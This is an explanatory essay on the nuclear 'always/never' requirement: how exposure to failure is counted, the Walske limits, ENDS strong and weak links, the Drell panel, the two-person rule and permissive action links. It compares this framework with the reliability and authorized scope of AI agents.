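# The Always/Never Requirement: Accident Exposure in Nuclear Arsenals and in AI Systems

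## What "always" and "never" require, and how exposure to failure is counted

The always/never requirement is a nuclear-armed state's demand that its weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never operate by accident, by malfunction or without authority. Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the armed forces hold the weapons for most of their lives and an agency of the Department of Energy designs and builds them.

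A similar pair of demands now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent should do what its user has legitimately asked and stay within its authorized scope, meaning the actions it may take and the systems it may use. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while a popular AI system handles requests every second. This difference in frequency of use affects how failures add up and how much evidence a clean safety record provides.

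### The double requirement

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) is a public guide to the US arsenal. Its publishers call it unofficial and "neither authoritative nor directive", but it states the double requirement plainly. According to its chapter *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". Insiders call this the "always/never rule". The official term for the combined safety, security and control of the weapons is surety, though the department says the US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of it.

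The binding text is a newer Department of Defense instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), in force since December 2024. It contains four surety standards, each beginning with the word "prevent". The armed forces must prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without orders, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorized access. All four belong to the never requirement. Other documents cover the always requirement, for example the operational testing rules of US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear strike. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), those rules include a reliability figure for the crews, the probability that they receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to commit the weapon.

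War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* and other accounts credit the name "always/never dilemma" to Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University and the author of *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over US nuclear weapons. The dilemma is that measures that help one half of the requirement, such as giving lower commanders the power to launch, can weaken the other. Deterrence rests on the always half. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an adversary who thought a first strike could disable the American arsenal would have a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis. A weapon that fails too easily is therefore dangerous, but even one accidental detonation might start an escalation toward general war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents,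 took up Feaver's phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concluded that political leaders had asked the military "to do the impossible".

### Reliability and safety are different properties

Weapons engineers call the "always" requirement reliability and the "never" requirement safety. Reliability is the probability that a weapon performs as its designers and the military intended. Safety is the prevention of a nuclear detonation under all circumstances except when the President directs one. According to the Department of Defense, safety "is concerned with how things fail", whereas reliability concerns what must work.

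A design change can make a weapon more reliable but less safe, or the reverse. If an engineer adds a second electrical path to the detonators, the weapon can still fire when the first path breaks. But stray current from a lightning strike also has a second way in, so safety may go down. An extra switch that blocks current until it receives the right signal makes the weapon safer, but it is one more part that can jam when somebody wants the weapon to fire. The department also prefers passive safety features to active ones, because a weapon must stay safe in an accident whether or not anyone is there to intervene.

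Reliability is required only in normal environments, while safety is required in both normal and abnormal ones. A normal environment is anything the military expects a weapon to go through in storage, transport and wartime use without losing reliability. The handbook's examples include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, the force of a missile launch and a drop of up to two inches in a container. Abnormal environments include crashes, fires, lightning strikes and bullet impacts. A warhead that burns in an aircraft fire and no longer works has still met its requirements if it did not detonate.

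### Two halves, two denominators

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the count of occasions on which a failure could happen. Exposure can be counted in uses, hours, weapon lifetimes or accidents, and the always and never halves of the requirement need different denominators.

For the "always" half, the natural unit is the demand, an occasion on which somebody calls on the system to do its job. Strategic Command's figure for its crews, for example, is the probability that a crew will carry out a valid order. Real demands of this kind have almost never occurred. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US military has always prepared for nuclear war and never fought one. That makes two wartime demands in just over eighty years.

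Exposure under the "never" requirement builds up constantly, because a weapon could go off by accident in any hour of its existence, and lifting, loading or flying it adds further chances. An illustrative arsenal of 1,000 weapons accumulates about 8.8 million weapon-hours a year, even if none are fired. The Department of Defense accordingly sets its limits on accidental detonation per weapon lifetime for normal environments and per accident for abnormal ones.

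The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction forbids intentionally exposing nuclear weapons to abnormal physical environments, such as fires. This rule makes sense only as a way to limit the number of chances to fail, because it reduces how often weapons are exposed to fire without making them any safer in one.

### How industrial safety standards make the split precise

Engineers who build shutdown systems for chemical plants and signalling for railways faced the same problem of choosing a denominator. Their answer is in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical or programmable equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand describe its three demand modes in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. In low-demand mode, the safety function is needed less than once a year, as with an emergency shutdown. In high-demand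 mode, it is needed more often than that. In continuous mode, it is always needed, as with the railway equipment that controls the position of a rail switch.

The classes need different measures because their failures show up differently. A shutdown valve that has rusted in place is dangerous, but nobody notices and nobody comes to harm until the pressure rises. The useful number is the probability that the valve is already broken when the demand comes. If the rail switch fails, a hazard may follow at once, and the useful number is how often it fails per hour. The standard groups the targets into four safety integrity levels, which Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, tabulate for the process industry's companion standard:

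| Safety integrity level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (strictest) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

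The right-hand column looks ten thousand times stricter mostly because it uses different units. In the arithmetic of *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that fails once in 100 million hours fails about once in 10,000 years. A function that fails once in 10,000 demands also fails about once in 10,000 years if it faces one demand a year. The columns therefore agree at one demand a year and differ at higher or lower rates.

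The boundary is a convention. The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also compared how often demands occur with how often inspections do, and the IEC's online dictionary still includes that test in its entry *mode of operation (SIL)* (2025). Under the test, demands in low-demand mode come no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are planned inspections that look for hidden faults.

Proof tests matter because hidden faults accumulate between them. Suppose such faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour and a technician tests the equipment every τ hours. The chance that the equipment is broken rises from about zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next one. The average, λτ/2, is the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and colleagues apply this formula to a valve system that must open when gas pressure in a plant gets too high, with hidden faults arising at 4.1 per million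 hours. If the pressure rises twice a year, the tolerable failure probability is 0.005, and the system must be tested about every 2,400 hours. If it rises twenty times a year, the tolerable probability falls to 0.0005 and the interval to 244 hours, or 36 tests a year. So much testing wears the equipment out, so they recommend that operators also count correct responses to real demands as evidence that the system works. For equipment that is never used, all the evidence must come from tests.

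IEC 61508 does not cover warheads, but its categories fit them well. The always requirement is the most extreme form of a low-demand function. The never requirement is a continuous function, because the weapon's safety features must keep it in a safe state throughout its ordinary life. The standard formula for a low-demand hazard multiplies the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand. With no demands, the product is zero however unreliable the equipment is, so an arsenal of duds would have no recorded failures until someone ordered its use. The formula for a continuous function has no demand rate, so the never hazard persists even if nobody ever gives that order.

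Industrial safety systems are generally built so that acting is the safe direction, whereas with a nuclear weapon failing to act is the safe outcome and acting without cause is the catastrophe. When a plant's safety system activates for no reason, engineers call it a spurious trip, and it usually results in lost production. A spurious trip can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a railway signalling system that trips and leaves staff to direct trains by hand, with more room for human error.

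### How failures add up

Two formulas connect a failure rate to an amount of exposure. Let p be the probability that a system fails on any one use and N the number of uses. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, and the system does not change between them, the chance that all N go well is (1 − p)^N. So:

- the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N;
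- the expected number of failures is pN.

Suppose p, the chance of failure per use, is one in a million. The chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% in 1,000 uses and about 63% in a million. In a billion uses a failure is virtually certain, with 1,000 expected. The system is equally reliable in each case, but its managers can reasonably hope never to see a failure in 1,000 uses, while at a billion they need a procedure for handling a thousand of them. A billion uses is modest for a consumer AI product, since 100 million people making ten requests each would reach it.

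Both assumptions are questionable. The expected number of failures, pN, doesn't require independence as long as p is the right average, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure does. Suppose 1,000 copies of a device share a design flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of making them all fail together, and that they otherwise never fail. The expected number of failures is still 0.001, just as with independent copies. But the chance of any failure is one in a million instead of about one in a thousand, and if one device fails, all 1,000 do. This is a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several copies or safeguards at once. The assumption of an unchanging system breaks down when parts age or a developer ships a new version of the software, because p then changes.

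The same algebra run backwards gives the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still consistent with having seen no failures. A system with failure rate p gets through N uses without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N for large N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time. A thousand uses without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure. When exposure is measured in hours, the bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Supporting a claim to the loosest rate allowed at level 4 for continuous operation, one failure in 100 million hours, would take 300 million failure-free hours. That is about 34,000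 years for one unit, or 34 years for a thousand identical units if no common cause links their failures.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, and an engineer who understands the mechanism may have good reasons to think so, but those reasons have to come from something other than the count. For very small N the approximation fails and the exact expression, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), is needed. Both atomic bombs dropped in 1945 detonated, but two successes in two demands rule out only failure rates above about 78%. Wartime use therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the present arsenal would work.

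### The comparison with AI and its critics

People compare AI with nuclear weapons mainly because they expect both to affect whole societies. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that within months of ChatGPT's release in 2022, leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an AI regulator. The comparison also extends to the devices used to meet the never requirement. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, on the need for a "permissive action link for AI", a reference to the lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code.

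Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, specialists in technology and security policy, reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for governing AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it has no scarce ingredient like plutonium for governments to control, and that its strategic value depends on how well it performs, whereas even an old, crude bomb transforms a state's position. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a future superintelligence might be an exception because it could give its creator a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

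Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case and came to a more favourable view. She found that much of their value does not depend on the two technologies being alike, because the nuclear case provides concepts and cautionary examples and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She also counts it as a result to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defence of scholarship, but it only partly answers Horowitz and Kahn's complaint that pursuing an atomic energy agency for AI takes time from more practical work.

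Horowitz and Kahn's argument about strategic value also has a consequence for safety that they do not pursue. A nuclear weapon serves its main purpose, deterrence, by existing, so its owner can get the full benefit while the number of demands stays at zero. AI is beneficial only when it is used, and more use brings more benefit, so its exposure to failure grows with its success. This is a reason to compare how the two kinds of system fail, even if one accepts everything Horowitz and Kahn say about non-proliferation.

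AI's generality makes the comparison harder in one respect. A warhead's never requirement centres on one event that everyone would recognize, a detonation that nobody ordered. Klyman and Piliero observe that no narrow capability separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, since a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. To estimate p for such a system, someone must first decide which of its uses count as failures.

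## How a warhead is designed not to explode in an accident

Early in the nuclear age, American bombs were safe from accidental nuclear explosion because they were usually incomplete. Crews kept the capsule of nuclear material in a separate container and put it into the bomb shortly before use, often in the bomb bay of an aircraft in flight. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in detonation safety, because "the weapon did not physically exist until the items were assembled". A bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 without any danger of a nuclear explosion. The conventional explosive in these bombs could still go off in a crash, and it did in several accidents of the period.

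Separate capsules, however, exposed workers to extra radiation and made the nuclear material hard to track, according to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012). Wolfgang is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the overall safety of US warheads. Nobody could insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight, and a country that feared a surprise attack wanted weapons it could use at once. In the late 1950s designers therefore moved to sealed weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already inside.

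From then on, an accident could involve a complete weapon, and safety depended on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, many of these switches ran on small motors that took a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, so a loose wire could trigger them just as a crew member could. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure and allowed arming only when the weapon seemed to be in flight. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft, as happened over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, goes through much the same drop as a bomb released on purpose.

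Engineers also assumed that in a fire, solder would melt and break the circuits, and a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. They used these assumptions in large probability calculations. Plummer and Greenwood write that some of the assumptions had no technical basis and that a short circuit might simply cause further damage.

### The Bunker Hill accident

On December 8, 1964, B-58 bombers were taxiing in line during an alert exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. According to the Defense Department's account, reprinted in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), jet blast from the aircraft ahead and the icy surface caused one crew to lose control while turning onto the runway. The bomber slid off the taxiway, its landing gear struck a concrete electrical manhole box, and it caught fire. Parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned. Contamination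 stayed in the immediate area, and crews later removed it.

The weapons had been in extreme cold and then in intense heat. Wolfgang says that the original designers had not anticipated this combination, and that the accident showed the need to build in safety systematically instead of designing each weapon for a list of environments. Donnell draws a similar lesson from Goldsboro and Bunker Hill, which is that designers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, and in the worst possible order.

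It is less clear that anyone drew this lesson at the time. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an internal history released with deletions, Stevens (2001) recalls no particular concern about Bunker Hill among Sandia's weapon developers. He took no part in the accident investigation and wrote decades later, so his memory isn't conclusive. But he went on to run Sandia's safety department and would likely have remembered a turning point. Bunker Hill was probably more important as an example for later engineers than as a cause of change in 1964. The crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 scattered plutonium and had a more immediate effect.

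### The Walske criteria

In March 1968 Carl Walske, chairman of the Defense Department's Military Liaison Committee, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then built the weapons, with numerical limits for accidental detonation. His limits apply before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the signal that must arrive before arming can begin, and when it has received no other input except specified ones such as monitoring:

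- in normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime;
- in abnormal environments, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure.

The letter also set a much looser limit, one in 10,000, for a warhead between launch and the final arming signal. All the limits concern component malfunctions, so they do not cover someone deliberately sending the right signals.

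According to Stevens, earlier requirements typically gave a probability of one in a million, but it was unclear whether this applied to a weapon, a year or the whole stockpile. Walske pointed out that if it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons would carry a risk of about one in 100 of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no politician could accept. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident. So Walske and the engineers kept that figure for accidents and chose one in a billion for everyday conditions, which brought the risk for 10,000 weapons down to one in 100,000.

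If a weapon lasts 30 years, the everyday limit of one in a billion per lifetime is about four chances in a quadrillion per hour. That is roughly 260,000 times lower than the lowest failure rate in the strictest class of the industrial standard IEC 61508.

The figure of one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile leaves out accidents. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, some involving several weapons. If 100 weapons went through severe accidents and each just met its limit, the combined chance of a nuclear explosion would be about one in 10,000, ten times the risk from everyday conditions. Most of the permitted risk would therefore come from accidents, and preventing some of them would reduce it as effectively as improving the hardware.

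A separate limit of the same year, the one-point safety rule, covers accidental detonation of the shell of conventional high explosive that surrounds the plutonium core, or pit, in most warheads. In a deliberate detonation, the explosive squeezes the pit from all sides, whereas a bullet or a fire would probably set it off at one place. If the explosive detonates at any single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself must meet this limit, without help from any added safety device.

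The words "any one point" rule out an earlier kind of calculation that Stevens describes. For one design, the chance of a nuclear yield was about one in 1,000 if the explosive went off at one particular point. The chance that an accident would set it off at exactly that point was perhaps another one in 1,000, so the combined estimate was one in a million. The 1968 wording requires the weapon to meet the limit whichever point detonates. Stevens took the episode as a warning about multiplying estimated probabilities, since people tend to lose track of the error in each estimate.

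### Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety

Walske's letter specified what the laboratories had to achieve but not how. Sandia created a department for weapon safety in July 1968 and put Stevens in charge. Stevens recalls that his group of about half a dozen engineers had two years to improve safety by orders of magnitude or return to ordinary development work.

According to Weaver, safety engineers tested real components in fires and other abnormal conditions. They found that wires on opposite sides of a warhead could touch, that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. They showed the damaged parts to managers and visiting officials in what they called the "burned board room". The engineers concluded that nobody could list every possible accident or predict how ordinary parts would behave in one, so they made safety depend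 on a few special parts that would fail predictably whatever happened around them. This approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), has three main principles (isolation, incompatibility and inoperability) and a fourth, independence, which supports them.

Isolation means enclosing the parts needed for a detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. The space inside is called the exclusion region. Plummer and Greenwood point out that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless, because some energy has to get in to fire it. The barrier therefore has a few openings, and a rugged mechanical switch called a strong link blocks each one.

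A strong link must let energy through on command but not in an accident. Under the principle of incompatibility, the command must not resemble anything an accident could produce. Wolfgang notes, for example, that designers avoid using 440-volt three-phase power as a signal because it is a common commercial supply. ENDS instead uses a unique signal, a complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses. Plummer and Greenwood say the pattern often has 24 events. If each event can be one of two kinds, a random sequence has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching the right pattern. Stray signals are not truly random, however, and engineers also check each pattern against signals that occur naturally. Most strong links allow a single try. After a wrong pattern, the mechanism locks in the safe position and further signals have no effect. This makes the always requirement harder to meet, because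 an error in a genuine command could also disable the weapon.

Each modern firing system has two strong links with different patterns. The Department of Defense explains that one responds to human intent. A person must enter its pattern, which the weapon does not store. The other responds to the weapon's flight path, and a sensing system supplies its pattern only when the weapon follows the expected trajectory. An accidental drop might resemble the start of a real flight, but it would not supply the pattern that a person must enter.

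No barrier survives every fire, so ENDS also needs inoperability. Engineers include a weak link, at least one deliberately fragile part that detonation requires. It is often a capacitor, which stores the electrical energy for the detonators, made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. The weak link must fail permanently before the strong links or the barrier do. Energy may reach the firing circuit after heat damages the strong links, but by then the circuit no longer works. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel padlock in the same fire.

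The strong link and the capacitor must be close together for this to work. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation of strong links the capacitor was not always nearby, so a local hot spot could damage the strong link before the capacitor failed. Donnell calls the aim of the whole system "assured safety", meaning that the barrier must keep energy away from the critical parts until the weapon can no longer work.

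Wolfgang shows how the principles combine in three situations. In ordinary storage, a stray signal would have to get past a simple internal safety switch and both strong links. If each fails one time in 1,000, all three fail together one time in a billion. In a transport accident with a fallen power line, he assumes that the internal switch is broken, which leaves the two strong links and a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. Finally, he adds a fuel fire. Once a strong link gets hot enough, engineers can no longer vouch for it, so safety depends on the weak link having already melted. These three cases correspond to the Walske limits, but only the first two reach them by multiplying failure probabilities.

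### Why two parts are better than one, and when they are not

Independence is the principle that makes the multiplication possible. A single switch with a failure rate of one in a million would do the same job as two strong links, but Wolfgang says that it would be almost impossible to verify. He estimates that engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factory would ever make. The zero-failure bound gives an even larger number, about three million tests, against about 3,000 for a limit of one in 1,000. So Sandia puts two parts in series and tests each to the easier standard:

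0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Weaver adds that this calculation is valid only if the ways in which the two parts can fail are truly independent, and that this gets harder to achieve as a system becomes more complex. Suppose that, besides their separate failures, the two strong links share one fault that defeats both. It might be a bad batch of metal or a mistake in the analysis of how both switches behave when crushed. If this common-cause failure has a probability of only 1 in 100,000 per accident, the total becomes:

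0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011, or 1.1 in 100,000.

This is eleven times the Walske limit for accidents. The shared fault is a hundredth as likely as the failure of either part alone, but it accounts for about 90% of the total. A third strong link with the same weakness would barely change the result, because the shared fault would defeat it too.

The shared fault also brings back the verification problem. To show that it happens less often than once in 100,000 accidents, engineers would need to test about 300,000 complete pairs. If they test the two switches separately, they may never see it. Sandia's method therefore replaces one claim that nobody can test, the reliability of a single part, with another, the independence of two parts. This is still an improvement, because engineers can support the claim of independence by, for example, giving the two parts different mechanisms, signals and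 materials. But the one-in-a-million figure depends on the argument for independence as much as on test results.

Plummer and Greenwood say that Sandia's designers generally use two different types of strong link to prevent shared failures, and that ideally each would also have its own weak link. That isn't always possible, because space inside a warhead is limited and few kinds of weak link are acceptable. Fire is the most obvious common cause of failure, since it can destroy both strong links at once. Protection against fire depends on the weak link failing before the strong link does, rather than on multiplying small probabilities, and engineers can measure a part's melting point.

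Donnell says it is impossible to "test-in" safety. Tests of severe accidents destroy the hardware, facilities for some of them do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every accident. Sandia instead requires at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones. The subsystems must be passive, and engineers must be able to show that they are safe without knowing exactly what the accident will be. Reviewers from outside the design team then look for flaws.

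### The Drell panel and the cost of safer explosives

Twenty-two years after Walske's letter, Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to examine the stockpile. The House Armed Services Committee published their findings as *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). Sandia had developed ENDS in 1972, and the first bomb to include it entered service in 1977, but at the start of 1990 only 52% of US weapons had it. The others did not meet the official safety criteria and were waiting to be retired or modernized.

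The panel was most worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that the Air Force kept on bombers ready for immediate take-off. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine start, or another aircraft crashing nearby, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The Defense Secretary took the missile off alert only in June 1990, after the concerns became public. New computer models that simulated explosions in three dimensions also alarmed the panel. They showed that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than scientists had believed from earlier two-dimensional calculations.

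The delay had several causes. According to Stevens, Walske's letter had said that the new limits should not increase development times or costs. According to Weaver, the military also worried about wartime reliability, which was why the Army had resisted a new switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s. The panel quoted a 1985 review that found it "distressing" that work on existing weapons began only in 1984, although the technical means had been available since 1973.

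The panel also said that engineers could gain confidence from experiments and from teams assigned to look for weaknesses, but that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a risk was only one in a million or one in a billion. It therefore wanted those who claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof, and did not consider a lack of evidence of danger sufficient.

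ENDS prevents an accident from arming a weapon. It does not stop a crash or a fire from setting off the conventional explosive and scattering plutonium. For that, designers can use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to detonate. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990), in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from the panel's report, compare the two types:

| Approximate minimum needed for a detonation | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
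|---|---|---|
| Explosive charge to set it off | 0.001 ounces | more than 4 ounces |
| Diameter for the detonation to spread | 0.1 inches | 0.5 inches |
| Shock pressure | 20 kilobars | 90 kilobars |
| Impact speed | 100 miles per hour | 1,200–1,300 miles per hour |

An aircraft crash can easily exceed 100 miles per hour but is unlikely to reach 1,200. The panel estimated that a detonation of the explosive in one warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, while a fire could contaminate about one.

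Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes larger and heavier. Only 25% of the stockpile had it in 1990. Nuclear artillery shells had very little room for it. The designers of the W88, the warhead of the Navy's Trident II submarine missile, could have used it but chose conventional explosive in 1983. With insensitive explosive, the Navy would have had to accept a somewhat lower yield for each warhead, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight.

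The Navy argued that the safety benefit would be very small because its missiles are kept at sea or at isolated bases. The panel thought the Navy had neglected the exposure during submarine loading. Trident II warheads sit around the rocket's third stage, which uses a propellant that can detonate, and the Navy loads the missiles with the warheads already attached. If the propellant exploded during loading, fragments could hit several warheads from the side. Switching to a safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4%. The panel also observed that the danger would disappear if crews attached the warheads after the missile was in its launch tube. It asked for a review of the whole design but did not say that the Navy had to change it.

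Another feature, the fire-resistant pit, surrounds the plutonium with a continuous barrier that holds it in place when it melts. The panel said that existing designs could contain plutonium in an aircraft fuel fire at about 1,000°C for several hours. They might not withstand burning missile propellant, which is much hotter, and they fail if the explosive detonates. The panel therefore considered fire-resistant pits useful mainly in warheads that also have insensitive explosive. It recommended both features for all bombs and cruise missiles carried by aircraft, and ENDS for every weapon.

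### What changed after 1990

The military slowly closed the gap in electrical safety, mainly by retiring older weapons. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no unique-signal strong links. In 2012 Wolfgang reported that all modern US weapon systems followed the ENDS principles. The Department of Defense said in 2020 that every US warhead met the one-in-a-billion, one-in-a-million and one-point safety limits. It also acknowledged that not every warhead had every available safety feature, because designers had to weigh each feature against performance. Insensitive explosive is still incompatible with some weapons because of its weight and size, the reason the panel gave.

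The United States has mostly renewed its arsenal by refurbishing existing warheads, which limits how much safety can improve. New strong links and weak links can go into an old design without a nuclear test. Changing the explosive alters the nuclear part of the weapon, and Plummer and Greenwood say that after nuclear testing ended, the design laboratories refused to certify weapons with substantial changes to that part. As of 2014, according to Weaver, refurbishment programmes were under way for four weapons. The B61-12, a new version of the B61 bomb, was due to get better strong and weak links, but officials had set aside more ambitious safety proposals because of the cost and time involved.

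Weaver was also concerned about lost knowledge. The laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s, and when they began work on the refurbished W76-1 warhead in the mid-2000s, the new engineers had to work out why their predecessors had made particular choices. Most specialists outside the programme still seem to have been satisfied with the hardware. At a 2012 workshop organized by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists, few participants were greatly worried about warhead safety. They were far more concerned about cost, command and control, and security threats such as cyberattacks.

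## How locks, codes and launch authority trade readiness against restraint

A strong link keeps stray electricity out of a warhead, but it opens for anyone who can supply the right signal. A person who wants a detonation can study the manual, bring tools and follow the steps in order. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret review by the company that then ran the Sandia laboratory, sorted the hazards into four groups: equipment that fails on its own, equipment that fails in an accident, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorized acts. Sandia's engineers warned that the usual safeguards might work less well against deliberate acts, because the person wants the weapon to go off.

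The engineers had in mind, among others, crews who acted on faulty local intelligence, saboteurs, people suffering from psychosis, and allied forces that took over American weapons stationed with them. They also recommended cutting the field manuals, whose detail they thought might help an unauthorized user.

The Walske limits of 1968 cover only malfunctions. A similar limit for deliberate acts would be hard to verify, because engineers can burn a hundred switches and count the failures but have no comparable test for mutiny. An intruder who learns how one method failed will also try another.

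### Two people and their records

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or to launch one single-handedly. In the launch centres for Minuteman, the American land-based intercontinental missile, two officers check a launch order against a sealed code kept in a safe with two locks. Both must agree that the order is genuine and then turn their keys at the same time. A crew in another centre must do the same before the missiles will launch.

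Suppose that each officer has a one-in-1,000 chance of ever trying to launch without orders. If the two act independently, the chance that both try this is one in a million. Suppose also that each has a 1% chance of failing to carry out a valid order. Either failure stops the launch, so the crew fails about 2% of the time. The two-person rule therefore makes misuse a thousand times less likely but roughly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. As with two strong links, the benefit depends on independence. Two friends can plot together, and a convincing forged order would deceive both officers.

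Some weapons in 1961 had a crew of one, so the two-person rule could not apply once that person was in place. Sandia's engineers suggested that a coded lock might restore the rule's intent, because someone elsewhere would have to supply the code.

In personnel screening, commanders and medical staff look for drug use, mental illness and unreliable behaviour, and remove people who no longer qualify. The limits of this screening became public in 2014. According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, an Air Force drug investigation involving 11 officers also uncovered 34 who had been cheating on their monthly certification exams. Eventually, 92 missile officers lost their certification. The Arms Control Association reported that all the known cheating by launch officers took place at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which had 150 missiles, and that the Air Force removed nearly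 half of the base's 190 missile officers from duty.

The Air Force said the cheating didn't raise the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch, because the weapons had redundant safeguards. This is plausible because cheating on an exam doesn't help anyone launch a missile. But it barely addresses the always requirement. The exams were meant to check that officers knew their jobs, and the base then had to manage with about half of those officers.

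### The permissive action link

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe on its allies' aircraft and missiles. By one account, a visiting inspection team found an armed aircraft on a German runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded by a lone 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot decided to take off, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

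President Kennedy responded with National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 6, 1962). It committed the government to buy permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks mentioned earlier, for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out the options a week earlier. He listed four things that a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

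- stop a single psychotic individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements for US control;
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
- keep a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought other measures had already achieved at least part of the first aim. The available hardware could not achieve the last aim, because someone with enough time could work around the lock. That aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tampered with it.

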